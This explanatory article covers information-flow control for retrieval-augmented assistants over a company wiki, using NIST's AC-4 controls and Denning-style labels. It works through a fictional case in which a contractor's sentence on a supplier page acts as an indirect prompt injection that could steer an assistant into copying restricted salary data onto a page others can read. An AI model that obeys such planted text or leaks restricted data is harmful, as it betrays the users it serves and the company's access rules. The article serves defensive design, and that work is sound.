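# Information-Flow Control for Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Instructions Hidden in Wiki Pages

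## How an assistant answers from a company wiki, and how a page can carry instructions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches text relevant to a question from a store and gives both to a language model, which writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name. A model's training data ends at a fixed date and leaves out a company's private pages, and giving the model current text is much easier than retraining it. So companies build assistants that search their wikis, tickets and files. Atlassian, which makes the wiki software Confluence, says its search and chat assistant, Rovo, has more than five million monthly users.

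An assistant that answers from a company wiki can go wrong in two ways that have little to do with how capable the model is. Its answer can draw on a page that the person asking isn't allowed to see, or a page can contain text that the model follows as an instruction. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, applies to both problems. It sets rules for where information may go, and what it may influence, after a person or program has read it. The US federal catalogue of security controls lists it as AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement".

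### Three pages and a contractor

Ana, Ben and Chloe work at a small fictional company. All three can read the on-call guide, which gives the steps to take when a service fails at night, and the supplier page, which lists the outside firms the company depends on, with contacts and contract terms. Only Chloe can read the pay bands, which show the salary range for each grade.

Staff can edit the supplier page, and so can an outside contractor who keeps some of the contact details up to date. Among those details is a sentence addressed to the assistant. The contractor may have written it, or may have pasted it in from elsewhere without noticing. What follows depends on where the sentence is, not on how it is worded.

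### From page to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the path from page to reader into six stages: sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, context assembly, generation, and response. Suppose Ana, on duty at three in the morning, asks the assistant who to call about a failed payment gateway.

A connector copies the wiki long before anyone asks the assistant a question. Atlassian's *Confluence* connector description lists comments, attachments, databases, whiteboards and smart links among the indexed objects, so a comment under a page enters the store much as the page does. A parser then reduces all this to plain text. *PIXELRAG* (2026) points out that research on RAG mostly assumes clean text and skips over the parser. The copy also has to be kept current. For its Copilot assistant, Microsoft indexes new documents on shared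 sites daily and changes to already indexed documents immediately, so an edit can affect answers almost as soon as someone saves it.

Whole pages are too long and too varied to search well, so the system cuts them into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. Microsoft recommends starting with chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 2,000 characters, with a 25% overlap between neighbours. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations* lists defaults of 1,024 tokens and a 256-token overlap, also 25%. With Microsoft's numbers, a new chunk begins every 384 tokens, so a supplier page of 1,500 tokens becomes four chunks. Small chunks can match a question more precisely, but they lose the banner at the top of the page, the name of the last editor and the list of people who may read the page unless the system deliberately attaches these to every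 chunk. The chunk containing the contractor's sentence looks like any other, and most of it is legitimate contact details.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When Ana's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too. A common measure of closeness between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector c is the cosine of the angle between them:

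cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system scores the chunks and keeps the best k. If the relevant chunk of the on-call guide scores 0.81, the supplier chunk 0.74 and the pay bands 0.35, and k is 2, the system keeps the guide and supplier chunks. It selects the contractor's text only because that text is close to the question, without anyone deciding that it should be used in Ana's emergency.

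Real products also use signals other than closeness of meaning. Atlassian says Rovo considers recency, project and what people clicked on before. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes pipelines over internal documentation that put the most recent incident instructions first and filter out whatever the current user cannot see. Vendors now commonly promise this kind of permission filter. Atlassian says it enforces permissions at the time of each query, Microsoft says it limits Copilot to content the current user is authorised to access, and OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* promises the same. If the filter works, Ana's results leave out the pay bands even when she asks about salaries, but they can still include the supplier page, which she is entitled to read.

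The system now assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces an output. It consists of the system message with the developer's standing instructions, the question, the retrieved chunks and any earlier turns of the conversation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, stresses that applications often build this context at runtime, differently for each query. Nobody can then proofread it beforehand. *EvidenT* (2026) reports a pilot in which 55 employees sent about 4,000 queries in one month to an assistant that drew on wikis, policy manuals and product documentation. The assistant answered live, with a separately assembled context for each query. Users ordinarily see only the answer, not the context.

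The model generates its output one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything in the context. The pilot assistant's prompt included an instruction to add citations.

Citations help a reader check an answer, but the model writes them too, and a chunk can influence an answer without being cited.

In the simplest product the story ends when the answer appears on Ana's screen. Many assistants go further and call tools, that is, programs that search, send or write something. The actions in Atlassian's *How to use Rovo* include creating Confluence pages, so an answer can become a page, and the next import can feed that page to somebody else's question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a wider shift from one fixed retrieval to "agentic" RAG, where the model itself decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. They write the agent's working memory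 at step t as M_t. The agent picks its next action on the basis of M_t, and whatever a search returns joins the memory:

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {o_t}

Here o_t is the new observation, such as a retrieved chunk. A supplier chunk that arrives at the first step is therefore still in memory at the fifth, when the agent chooses whether to send a message. Practical systems prune and summarise their memory, but a summary of the supplier chunk still comes partly from the contractor.

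### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022) named prompt injection in September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which described examples Riley Goodside had published the day before. In these examples, text submitted for a routine task also contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of doing the task. This is direct prompt injection, in which the text comes from the person using the model. The damage often affects only that person, since other people's questions go to the model separately.

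In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, which they defined as text placed in material that a model will later read, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. They considered an innocent user whose assistant retrieves the attacker's text. Their taxonomy covers the ways such text can reach a model (retrieved pages, incoming email, text that a user copies without looking) and the possible harms, including data theft, fraud, manipulated summaries and loss of service. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications built on GPT-4. These qualitative demonstrations on the systems of early 2023 show that the attack can work, but not how often a given model would follow such instructions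 today.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection by what the attacker controls. A direct injection requires access to the model's input box, while an indirect one requires only what they call resource control, the ability to modify a document that the model will read. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection. The wording can be identical in both cases. The contractor's sentence is an indirect injection because it is on the supplier page, but it would be a direct one if Ana typed it into the chat herself. Ana's question is harmless, so a filter that inspects only her question will not detect the injection.

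Planted text can affect an assistant's answer only if it reaches the model's context. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files, where an attacker may not know which files the agent will open. It records whether the agent encountered the planted text separately from whether it then did something unauthorised. On the company wiki, retrieval determines whether the model encounters the text. When Ben asks about holiday rules, the supplier page scores low, so the contractor's sentence never reaches the model. When Ana asks about the gateway, the model reads the sentence and may follow it, because models do not reliably separate instructions from other text.

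### Why a wiki is a special case

Anyone who builds an assistant for the open web knows that strangers wrote most of what it will read. People treat a wiki page, by contrast, as internal, because it carries the company's name, sits behind the company's login and often lists a colleague as its last editor. Yet much wiki text was pasted from elsewhere, such as a supplier's manual, a customer's email or a log copied during an incident. The page history shows the employee who pasted it, and the real source is easily lost.

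Write access is also broad. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* lists wikis among the places where an attacker could leave text for later retrieval, and asks developers to consider the risk from anyone who has ever had write access. The company can close the contractor's account on the last day of the contract, but the sentence will stay on the page until somebody deletes it. An attacker doesn't need to break in, either; Yang and colleagues include collaborators with legitimate access among the attackers they consider.

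Researchers have studied attacks that plant content before retrieval far more than defences at that stage. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 describe attacks that start this way. Only 4 of their 56 defence studies focus mainly on the same stage, by checking where stored knowledge came from or by repairing it. These counts reflect what researchers chose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often attacks happen, but they suggest that a company looking for ready-made ways to protect the store itself will find few studies to draw on.

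Having a person read the page is only a partial remedy, because the model reads the text a parser extracted, which can differ from what the person sees. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to the user of a web page could still reach the model. For Office files, which wikis hold as attachments, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compared the output of ten widely used extractors with what Word, Excel and PowerPoint display. In 19 kinds of location, at least one extractor picked up content that a person cannot see, and in 12, at least one dropped visible content. Files that exploited these differences misled all eight chat assistants and coding agents tested, even though the files contained no instructions. Showing the model a picture of the page would narrow the gap, and *PIXELRAG* explores retrieval over screenshots, but Li estimates that text extraction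 costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a vision model read it.

Much of the gap arises without an attacker. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) asked a model to list the requirements that had been marked in red or with a highlighter in real policy documents. They scored the lists by F1, which reaches 1 only when a list contains every marked requirement and nothing else. The score was 0.690 with a parser that kept the formatting, 0.150 with the popular converter docling, and 0.075 with plain text. With the docling version, the model also guessed, naming unmarked requirements about four times as often. About a third of the roughly 6,460 documents they scanned carried such colour or highlighting.

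This ordinary mess makes deliberate hiding harder to spot. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* looked for constructions that can make a file's displayed content differ from its extracted content.

Of 4,263 ordinary documents, 748 (17.5%) contained at least one of these constructions. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) gives a legitimate use for each construction, such as a hidden sheet that holds a lookup table or a description attached to an image. The common ones are not evidence of bad intent, though the rarer ones are worth checking. These figures all concern Office files and are not rates for wiki pages, but they do show that a colleague's approval of a document covers only the version the colleague saw.

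### Whose data, and whose text

If the model follows the contractor's sentence when Ana asks about the gateway, the problem is that an outsider has influenced what the assistant tells her or does for her. Her question involves no secret, and she may read both pages in the context.

Suppose Ben asks what a senior engineer earns, and the assistant searches the wiki through its own account, which can open every page. The pay bands score highest, enter the context and appear in the answer. No one has planted anything, and the model has done what Ben asked. Security specialists would call this a confidentiality problem, because it concerns whose data reaches the answer, and Ana's case an integrity problem. A fix for one can leave the other unsolved. A perfect permission filter, for example, would stop Ben's leak but still let the contractor's sentence through.

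When Chloe asks the assistant to compare next year's supplier costs with the cost of hiring, her context contains both the pay bands and the supplier page. If the contractor's sentence steers the model, and the model can edit the wiki on her behalf, the salary figures can end up on the supplier page, where Ana, Ben and the contractor can read them. Chloe was allowed to read both pages and to edit the supplier page.

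## Access control, flow control and what AC-4 requires

In Chloe's case, the assistant breaks no access rule when it copies the salary figures, because it is acting for her. To prevent this, the company needs a flow rule that stops text from the pay bands from ending up anywhere Ana, Ben or the contractor can read.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, has separate entries for access rules and flow rules. It is a catalogue of protective measures, called controls, from which an organisation chooses the ones a system needs. US federal agencies generally work from it. A private company like Ana's doesn't have to use it unless the company wants to sell cloud services to the government, but many companies use it anyway.

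### The two controls in NIST's words

AC-3, "Access Enforcement", requires an organisation to enforce "approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". Access here is a relation between a subject and a passive object, such as a file or a record. The subject is a user or a process acting on a user's behalf, which is a fair description of an assistant. Each AC-3 decision determines whether a particular subject may read or change a particular object.

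AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", covers "controlling the flow of information within the system and between connected systems". NIST explains that flow control is about the places information may move to, not about which people may open it, and that it takes no account of who reads the information later. An AC-4 decision therefore needs a source and a destination. Whether Chloe may open the pay bands is an AC-3 decision, which is usually made first.

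The boundary between AC-3 and AC-4 is not sharp. Both controls have optional additions, called control enhancements, which are numbered in brackets. Under AC-3(4), discretionary access control, a system can let anyone who may read a page pass its contents on, which is roughly how an ordinary company wiki works. AC-3(3), mandatory access control, is effectively flow control, because it stops a reader from passing information to unauthorised people or places and from choosing the security marking of a new document. NIST's two examples of mandatory policies, Bell-LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity, come from founding documents of the theory of labels.

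Discretion makes sense for a person like Chloe, who knows that salaries are sensitive. The company trusts her not to paste them into a page about suppliers. An assistant acting on her behalf has the same freedom but not necessarily her judgement, and the contractor's sentence may be in its context when it acts.

AC-4 requires an organisation to enforce "organization-defined information flow control policies", but leaves the organisation to write them. Most of the examples in NIST's discussion come from networking, such as blocking outside traffic that claims to come from inside, keeping export-controlled data from crossing the internet unencrypted, and refusing web requests that bypass the internal proxy. AC-4 therefore protects a wiki only if the organisation writes a flow policy that covers it. A company could run excellent firewalls under AC-4 and still have no rule about what its assistant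 may retrieve or where the answer may go.

### Which systems have to have AC-4

Few systems need the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Two reference sites, UpGuard's *AC-4* and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, list AC-4 in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one.

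FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, has its own baselines. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, which reproduces the catalogue as of May 2026, puts AC-3 in Classes B, C and D, but AC-4 only in the stricter Classes C and D. It adds AC-4(21) on separating flows to both, and AC-4(4) on encrypted information to Class D alone. No class includes AC-4(1) on security labels, AC-4(8) on content filters or AC-4(9) on human review. A cloud assistant can therefore meet a fairly demanding federal baseline without any of the enhancements that would help most with a wiki.

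NIST notes that enhancements 3 to 32 are mainly for cross-domain products, such as guards between networks with different security classifications, and that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities. Many of the enhancements begin with the condition "when transferring information between different security domains". A wiki with a single login normally counts as one domain, even if half its text came from suppliers. To use those enhancements, Ana's company would first have to define a domain boundary, for instance at the connector that copies pages into the assistant's store.

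### Ben, Chloe and Ana under the two controls

AC-3 is enough to stop Ben from learning what a senior engineer earns if the assistant checks Ben's permissions rather than those of its own account, which is allowed to read the figures when Ben is not. NIST says that organisations can enforce access within an application or service as well as across the whole system, so the retrieval program can check each chunk against Ben's permissions before the model reads it. The permission filters that vendors promise are meant to do this. An AC-4 policy could catch the same leak later, just before the answer reaches Ben's screen, but by then the model has read the figures and somebody has to work out whether the answer contains them.

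Access control can't stop the edit in Chloe's case, because every subject involved has permission. A flow policy that lets the pay bands flow to Chloe's screen but not to the supplier page would block it, whether the idea came from Chloe, the model's own error or the contractor's sentence. The policy doesn't have to detect the sentence, so it limits the damage even from an instruction that nobody noticed. I think this is the best argument for bringing AC-4 into the design of an assistant.

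Ana's case is harder to write a policy for. NIST mentions verifying write permissions before accepting information from another domain, but the contractor has write permission. The company could keep all text by outsiders out of the context, which would stop the sentence but also remove the phone number that Ana needs at three in the morning. A narrower policy would let the supplier page flow to Ana's screen but not into any tool call, so the text could inform an answer without triggering an action. AC-4's wording allows such a policy, but Ana would still be exposed to a wrong phone number, or to a misleading answer that she acts on herself.

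### Enhancements that depend on where text comes from

AC-4 has 32 numbered enhancements, two of which NIST has withdrawn. Some of the rest depend only on a text's source, type and destination. These work fairly well for retrieved pages, because a program can apply them without interpreting the text.

The most useful enhancement is AC-4(1), on security and privacy attributes. The system compares the attributes of the information with those of its source and destination, and responds when it meets a flow that the policy does not explicitly allow. In NIST's example, an object labelled Secret may flow to a destination labelled Secret, but an object labelled Top Secret may not. The company could label the pay bands as restricted to Chloe and the supplier page as open to staff and the contractor. A program could then refuse to copy the pay bands to the supplier page without reading the text of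 either. The difficulty is that the assistant writes new text, which has no label until the system assigns one.

AC-4(6) bases flow decisions on metadata, such as a page's author or type. NIST tells organisations to consider whether the metadata is accurate, whether it is protected against unauthorised changes and how firmly it is bound to the content. In a wiki, the recorded author can be wrong when somebody pastes in a supplier's text, and the binding can be lost when the indexer cuts a page into chunks without the author's name. AC-4(19) adds that metadata crossing between domains must itself go through filters. This is sensible for a wiki too, because a model may read page titles and image descriptions.

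AC-4(5) limits the embedding of one data type inside another, such as a file inside a file or a compressed archive. The limit should match what the inspection tools can handle, so if they can inspect two levels of embedding, the policy should prohibit a third. For a wiki, this means deciding which attachments the connector may index. The company's parser may not faithfully handle a spreadsheet inside a document inside a page, and leaving the spreadsheet out of the index does little harm if people can still open it by hand.

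Under AC-4(13), a system breaks information into "policy-relevant subcomponents" before sending it between domains, so that the enforcement mechanism can check the source, the classification or the attachments separately. RAG systems already split pages, but they do it by length. One chunk of the supplier page may hold both a colleague's paragraph and the contractor's sentence, so any single label for the chunk is wrong for part of it. Splitting where the author changes would fit AC-4(13) much better, but it would also produce some very short chunks, which might make search less accurate.

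AC-4(21) requires an organisation to separate flows, physically or logically, for the types of information it specifies. NIST says the purpose is to keep information from being mixed in transit. A straightforward way to apply this would be to keep pay data in a separate index that only Chloe's searches reach. Beyond that point, the control conflicts with how a RAG system works, because the system builds its context by mixing text from different sources. When Chloe asks her question about suppliers and hiring costs, text from separate indexes goes into the same context.

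### Enhancements that depend on what the text says

Other enhancements require a program or a person to check whether the content is acceptable. They work well when acceptable content has a definable form, which a paragraph of English does not have.

AC-4(8) covers policy filters. A filter on structure can check file types and the maximum length of a field. A filter on content can look for specific words, permitted values or hidden content. The organisation decides whether the system should block, strip, modify or set aside data that fails. In its discussion, NIST classes written language as unstructured data, which it defines partly by the difficulty of developing rule sets for it. A word list can't do much about the contractor's sentence, since an instruction to an assistant can consist entirely of words that belong on a supplier page. Supplier pages can also contain legitimate instructions,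 such as "Call this number first".

The check for hidden content looks more promising, because a program can tell whether text is hidden without judging its meaning. But a filter that blocked every file with a construction that can hide content would reject many of the ordinary documents examined in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*. It would also let the contractor's sentence through if it was visible.

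AC-4(15) requires a system to examine information crossing between domains for "unsanctioned information" and to prohibit its transfer. NIST's examples are malicious code, executable code that could do harm, and information unsuitable for release. Each organisation defines the category, so Ana's company could add "instructions addressed to the assistant" to the list. This would make the policy clear, but the company would still need a detector that can tell such instructions from the many harmless ones in an on-call guide.

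AC-4(25) requires sanitising data as it crosses between domains, to reduce malicious content or the spillage of sensitive information. The accompanying discussion covers the irreversible removal of data from hard drives, DVDs and paper, which is useful for disposing of equipment. It does not explain what it would mean to sanitise a paragraph that somebody still wants to use.

A neighbouring, more concrete enhancement, AC-4(24), has the system parse incoming data into an internal standard format and then regenerate it, which removes anything outside the specification. NIST rates this among the most effective mechanisms against malicious attacks. Macros and malformed files don't survive the rebuilding, but malicious instructions written in plain English do, because the rebuilt page contains the same sentences as the original.

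Such methods become useful again where a page doesn't need to be prose. AC-4(14) calls for filters that accept only fully specified formats, for example by restricting a field to certain characters. Suppose the company turned the supplier page into a table in which the phone column accepts only digits and the contract column only dates. Neither column could then hold an instruction. However, people who maintain contact lists tend to want a free-text column for notes, which would bring the problem back.

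AC-4(9) provides for human review, in place of filters or in addition to them, in cases that automation can't decide. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the roughly 4,000 contexts the model read in the *EvidenT* pilot, the review would take about 133 hours, most of one person's working month, and Ana would have to wait until the reviewer was awake. Reviewing pages when somebody edits them takes much less time, since a page changes far less often than people ask about it. The reviewer must then check the extracted text as well as the displayed page, or hidden text will get through.

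### What MITRE says about models and flows

NIST wrote AC-4 for systems in general. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is one published attempt to apply the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, but it is not government policy. It starts from MITRE's collection of known attacks on AI systems and recommends controls from the catalogue against them.

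Kressel and colleagues apply the Bell-LaPadula policy to the model itself. Under this policy, sensitive information must not flow from a more secure environment to a less secure one. They argue that if a locally run model does not change while it processes sensitive information, nothing can leak as a direct result, but that a model that does change must be assumed to contain the information and so needs the same protection as the data.

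This gives a company a good reason to prefer retrieval to retraining. A model trained on the whole wiki would need the same access restrictions as the pay bands, so Ben could not use it at all. With retrieval, the figures enter the context without changing the model. But they can still leak through the answer, any saved conversation and any page the assistant edits.

SAFE-AI also sorts risks by four parts of a system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the AI data. It defines AI data as data used for training and tuning. A wiki page that the assistant fetches to answer a question is used for neither, so anyone applying the framework to RAG has to decide where retrieved pages belong.

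### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST's standard way to adapt its control catalogue to a particular technology is an overlay. NIST says an overlay selects controls, modifies them where necessary, sets their parameters and adds guidance. Organisations are free not to use one. An overlay for assistants would be the natural place to specify what an AC-4 policy for retrieved pages should contain.

NIST (2025) announced a concept paper for a series of such overlays on 14 August 2025, under a project then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, presented the project's proposed use cases. In the first, which is close to Ana's assistant, employees use a language model with RAG to summarise or analyse information. The model runs on premises or at a third party, and it draws on the company's own data,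 web sources or both. Their list of risks includes indirect prompt injection, leaks from user interactions and the compromise of connected resources.

Where the model runs matters for AC-4, because every context sent to a third party is a flow between organisations. Dividing sources into local and web is less helpful, because the supplier page is local but an outsider writes part of it.

The concept paper also covers agents. Abaya, who summarised it for the IT company Pellera, describes an "enterprise copilot" that is connected to a user's email, files and calendar and can take actions such as creating events. Chloe's figures could spread furthest in this setting.

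The next document was an annotated outline for an overlay on predictive AI, issued in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). Its two examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes AC-4. It proposes AC-3 for the overlay but does not list AC-4. AC-4's place in the baseline can't by itself explain the omission, because the outline gives new guidance on least privilege (AC-6), which is also in the baseline. However, NIST calls the list incomplete, and a model that predicts pump failures raises fewer questions about information flow than one that reads the company wiki.

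One passage in the outline is relevant to the contractor's sentence. In its guidance on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST says that systems taking in data should parse the input to make sure it contains no system-level commands, much as they identify SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary data, such as a name. The comparison is reasonable for predictive systems that take in structured records, but it fits a wiki badly. SQL has a formal grammar, so a program can determine whether a string is a valid command. No such grammar identifies the English sentences that a language model will obey. An overlay for generative AI that repeated this guidance unchanged would require a parser that nobody knows how to write.

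No such overlay has appeared. NIST first planned to publish a draft for one use case early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target for the general volume and the predictive overlay to the quarter ending in June 2026. Generative AI would come next and agents last, with the whole series final in 2027 if resources allow. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and offers only the concept paper and the predictive outline.

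That update changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Only the terms changed. The use cases are still the assistants, predictive models and agents of the concept paper, and documents issued earlier keep their wording. The new abbreviation could confuse readers of SP 800-53, which already uses SI for its "System and Information Integrity" family of controls. SI-10, for example, is a control on checking input.

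### The taxonomy of attacks

NIST builds the overlays by mapping the attacks in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, to controls in SP 800-53, so an attack that the taxonomy describes poorly is likely to get poor guidance. Willison (2024), in *6th January 2024*, quoted that month's edition of the taxonomy as finding "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to direct or indirect adversarial prompting. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, also covers the security of AI agents. According to the OECD's policy database, that edition pairs each category of attack with mitigations and an assessment of their limits.

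NIST has since moved further from the idea that a defence can be finished. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems (NIST, 2026). For AC-4, this suggests that a content filter needs ongoing maintenance, with flow rules behind it for the cases it misses.

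On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition under a new number, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) says in its bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and adds a separate index of them. If NIST keeps to its method, it will use the index entries to develop the overlay for agents, the last in the planned series.

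## Labels, and keeping pages a user may not read out of the answer

A rule like AC-4(1) can't apply to an assistant's answer until the answer has a label. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning gave a way to work out the label from whatever went into the text. She was writing about programs on shared computers, but her method carries over to a wiki with little change.

### A label as a set of readers

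Denning's model puts every piece of data in a security class. The relation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from data in A and data in B. Denning showed that, under some mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, which is a partial order in which any two classes have a least upper bound, or join. The join is the lowest class that both A and B may flow into, so combined data gets a label as strict as its parts require. Most of the assumptions are needed for consistency. For instance, flow has to be transitive because a program that may copy a to b and then b to c can in effect copy a to c.

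Military levels form the simplest lattice. They run in a line from unclassified to top secret, and the join of two levels is the higher one. Denning's richer example used sets of properties. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a mixture of medical and financial information may go only into an object marked for both. For a wiki, the easiest label is the set of people who may read the page. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use labels of this kind and write the label of an item d as ℓ(d). For Ana's company:

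ℓ(on-call guide) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe}

ℓ(supplier page) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe, contractor}

ℓ(pay bands) = {Chloe}

The join is now the intersection of the reader sets, since anyone who receives a combination may learn something from each part. An answer that draws on the guide and the pay bands gets {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Chloe} = {Chloe}, so only Chloe may see it. An answer from the guide and the supplier page may go to the three employees but not to the contractor, even though the contractor wrote some of it. An answer can also have fewer permitted readers than any of its sources. If Ana and Ben can read one page and Ben and Chloe another, only Ben may read an answer that uses both.

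Denning separates destinations with a fixed class from destinations whose class follows their contents. The supplier page has fixed readers. If Chloe's assistant tries to save its comparison of supplier and hiring costs to that page, the system refuses, because the text is labelled {Chloe} and the page has three other readers. If the assistant saves the comparison as a new page, the system can label that page {Chloe}.

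Information can also move without anybody copying it. Denning's example is the program line "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts out nonzero, its value afterwards shows whether a was zero, even when the program skipped the assignment. She calls this an implicit flow. Ben could produce one by asking an assistant with too much access to tick a box in the on-call guide if senior engineers earn more than a certain amount. He would learn the answer whether the box was ticked or empty, and no salary figure would appear anywhere. A system that looks only for copied words will miss flows like this, so the label has to reflect whatever influenced the assistant's choice.

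### Non-interference and declassification

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started from what a person can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does, using certain commands, has no effect on what the second group sees. To test this, take the full history w of commands given to the system, delete those of the first group, G, and run the system again. For every possible history and every user u in the second group, the result should satisfy:

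view(u, w) = view(u, w without G's commands)

Let G be Chloe and the commands be her edits to the pay bands. Those edits do not interfere with Ben if he sees exactly the same screen whether or not she made them. This test is strict enough to cover even the existence of a file. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, if a file did not exist at the start, the system must keep telling an outsider that it does not exist, whatever others have since done to it. An assistant that answers "there is a page about this, but you may not open it" would fail the test because it reveals that the page exists.

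They left out one kind of leak, which they call the aggregation problem, where people use information they are allowed to see to infer information they aren't. If Ben is on a two-person team and is allowed to see its pay budget, he can subtract his own salary to work out his teammate's. The assistant hasn't shown him anything forbidden, so non-interference can't prevent this.

The test also rules out many things companies want to do. Chloe may have to tell Ana that hiring an engineer would cost more than keeping the supplier, and that sentence depends on the pay bands. Releasing it requires declassification, which Wutschitz and colleagues define as a deliberate and controlled expansion of the set of people who may access an item. They note that a partial declassification can also happen implicitly, for example when one user sends a document to another. When an assistant is involved, Chloe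 can deliberately allow Ana to have the conclusion without the figures, or the company can write a rule that allows it. A model that includes the sentence only because something in its context suggested it has leaked the information, since neither Chloe nor a company rule allowed the release.

### Non-interference for retrieval

Wutschitz and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, carried this property over to machine learning. Let D be the store of pages and U the set of people who will see the answer. They define D_U as the part of the store that every member of U may read:

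D_U = {x ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(x)}

Alone, Ana gets the guide and the supplier page. Chloe gets those two and the pay bands. In a chat between them, the assistant may use only what both can read, which is the intersection of their two sets:

D_{Ana} = {guide, supplier page}

D_{Chloe} = {guide, supplier page, pay bands}

D_{Ana, Chloe} = D_{Ana} ∩ D_{Chloe} = {guide, supplier page}

Adding people to a chat can reduce the pages the system can use in its answers, but never add to them. If Ana joins Chloe's chat, Chloe can no longer get answers that use the pay bands. Ana gets nothing new if Chloe joins hers.

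Now let f(x, D, U) be the system's output for a question x. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the output is a probability distribution. The system is non-interfering if, for every audience U, question x, set of outputs S and pair of stores D and D′:

if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

For Ana, D could be the real wiki and D′ the same wiki with every salary doubled, or with the pay bands deleted. The pages she is allowed to read are the same in all three versions, so the probability of any given answer must be the same too. She could still get two different answers if she asks twice, but the difference can't depend on the salaries.

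A system that retrieves only from D_U meets this definition almost trivially. It filters the store and then passes the question and the remaining pages to a model g, so that f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U). If D_U and D′_U are the same set, g receives the same input and must produce the same output distribution. This holds whatever g does with its input. Wutschitz and colleagues even assume the attacker has a full copy of the model and can ask it anything. Ben can't get the salaries by rephrasing his question, because the model never receives them.

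The proof does depend on everything outside g. The model's training data must not include restricted pages. Earlier turns of the conversation also count as data. If Chloe discusses the pay bands with the assistant and then invites Ana into the chat, the system has to drop those turns from the context. U has to be the real audience, including people who will read the chat later.

A smaller gap appears when a user forwards an answer. Wutschitz and colleagues label the output with the intersection of the retrieved items' labels, so if Chloe's answer uses only the guide and the supplier page, she may forward it to Ana. Strictly, this is slightly too permissive, because the search also compared the pay bands with Chloe's question, and their absence from the results is an implicit flow in Denning's sense. Most companies could accept a leak this small, but the proof covers only the answer shown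 to Chloe, not a copy she forwards.

### Why not train on the wiki instead?

Besides retrieval, developers can give a model private knowledge by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new text. Wutschitz and colleagues compare retrieval with two kinds of fine-tuning.

If a company fine-tuned a single model on everything, that model would need the same restrictions as the pay bands, so giving it to Ben would be a declassification. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can change the model, might justify declassifying it. The limit is set by a number, ε, with smaller values giving stronger protection. When ε and its companion parameter δ are both 0, the guarantee matches non-interference, provided that people can read what they contribute themselves, but the model learns nothing from the restricted pages. For larger values,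 somebody has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. The method also assumes that contributors write independently. A wiki is close to the worst case because colleagues repeat each other's facts, and a secret that appears in five people's pages gets weaker protection than a secret in one person's.

The other option is to fine-tune a separate model for each audience on D_U alone. This is non-interfering for the same reason as retrieval, but it can require too many models. Three employees form seven possible audiences, and 40 employees form more than a trillion. Many audiences share the same D_U, so fewer models may be enough in practice. Ana's company could use two, one for Chloe alone and one for every other audience. But each new restricted page can split the audiences further, and each edit or permission change requires retraining, whereas with retrieval the company can change a label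 and keep the same model.

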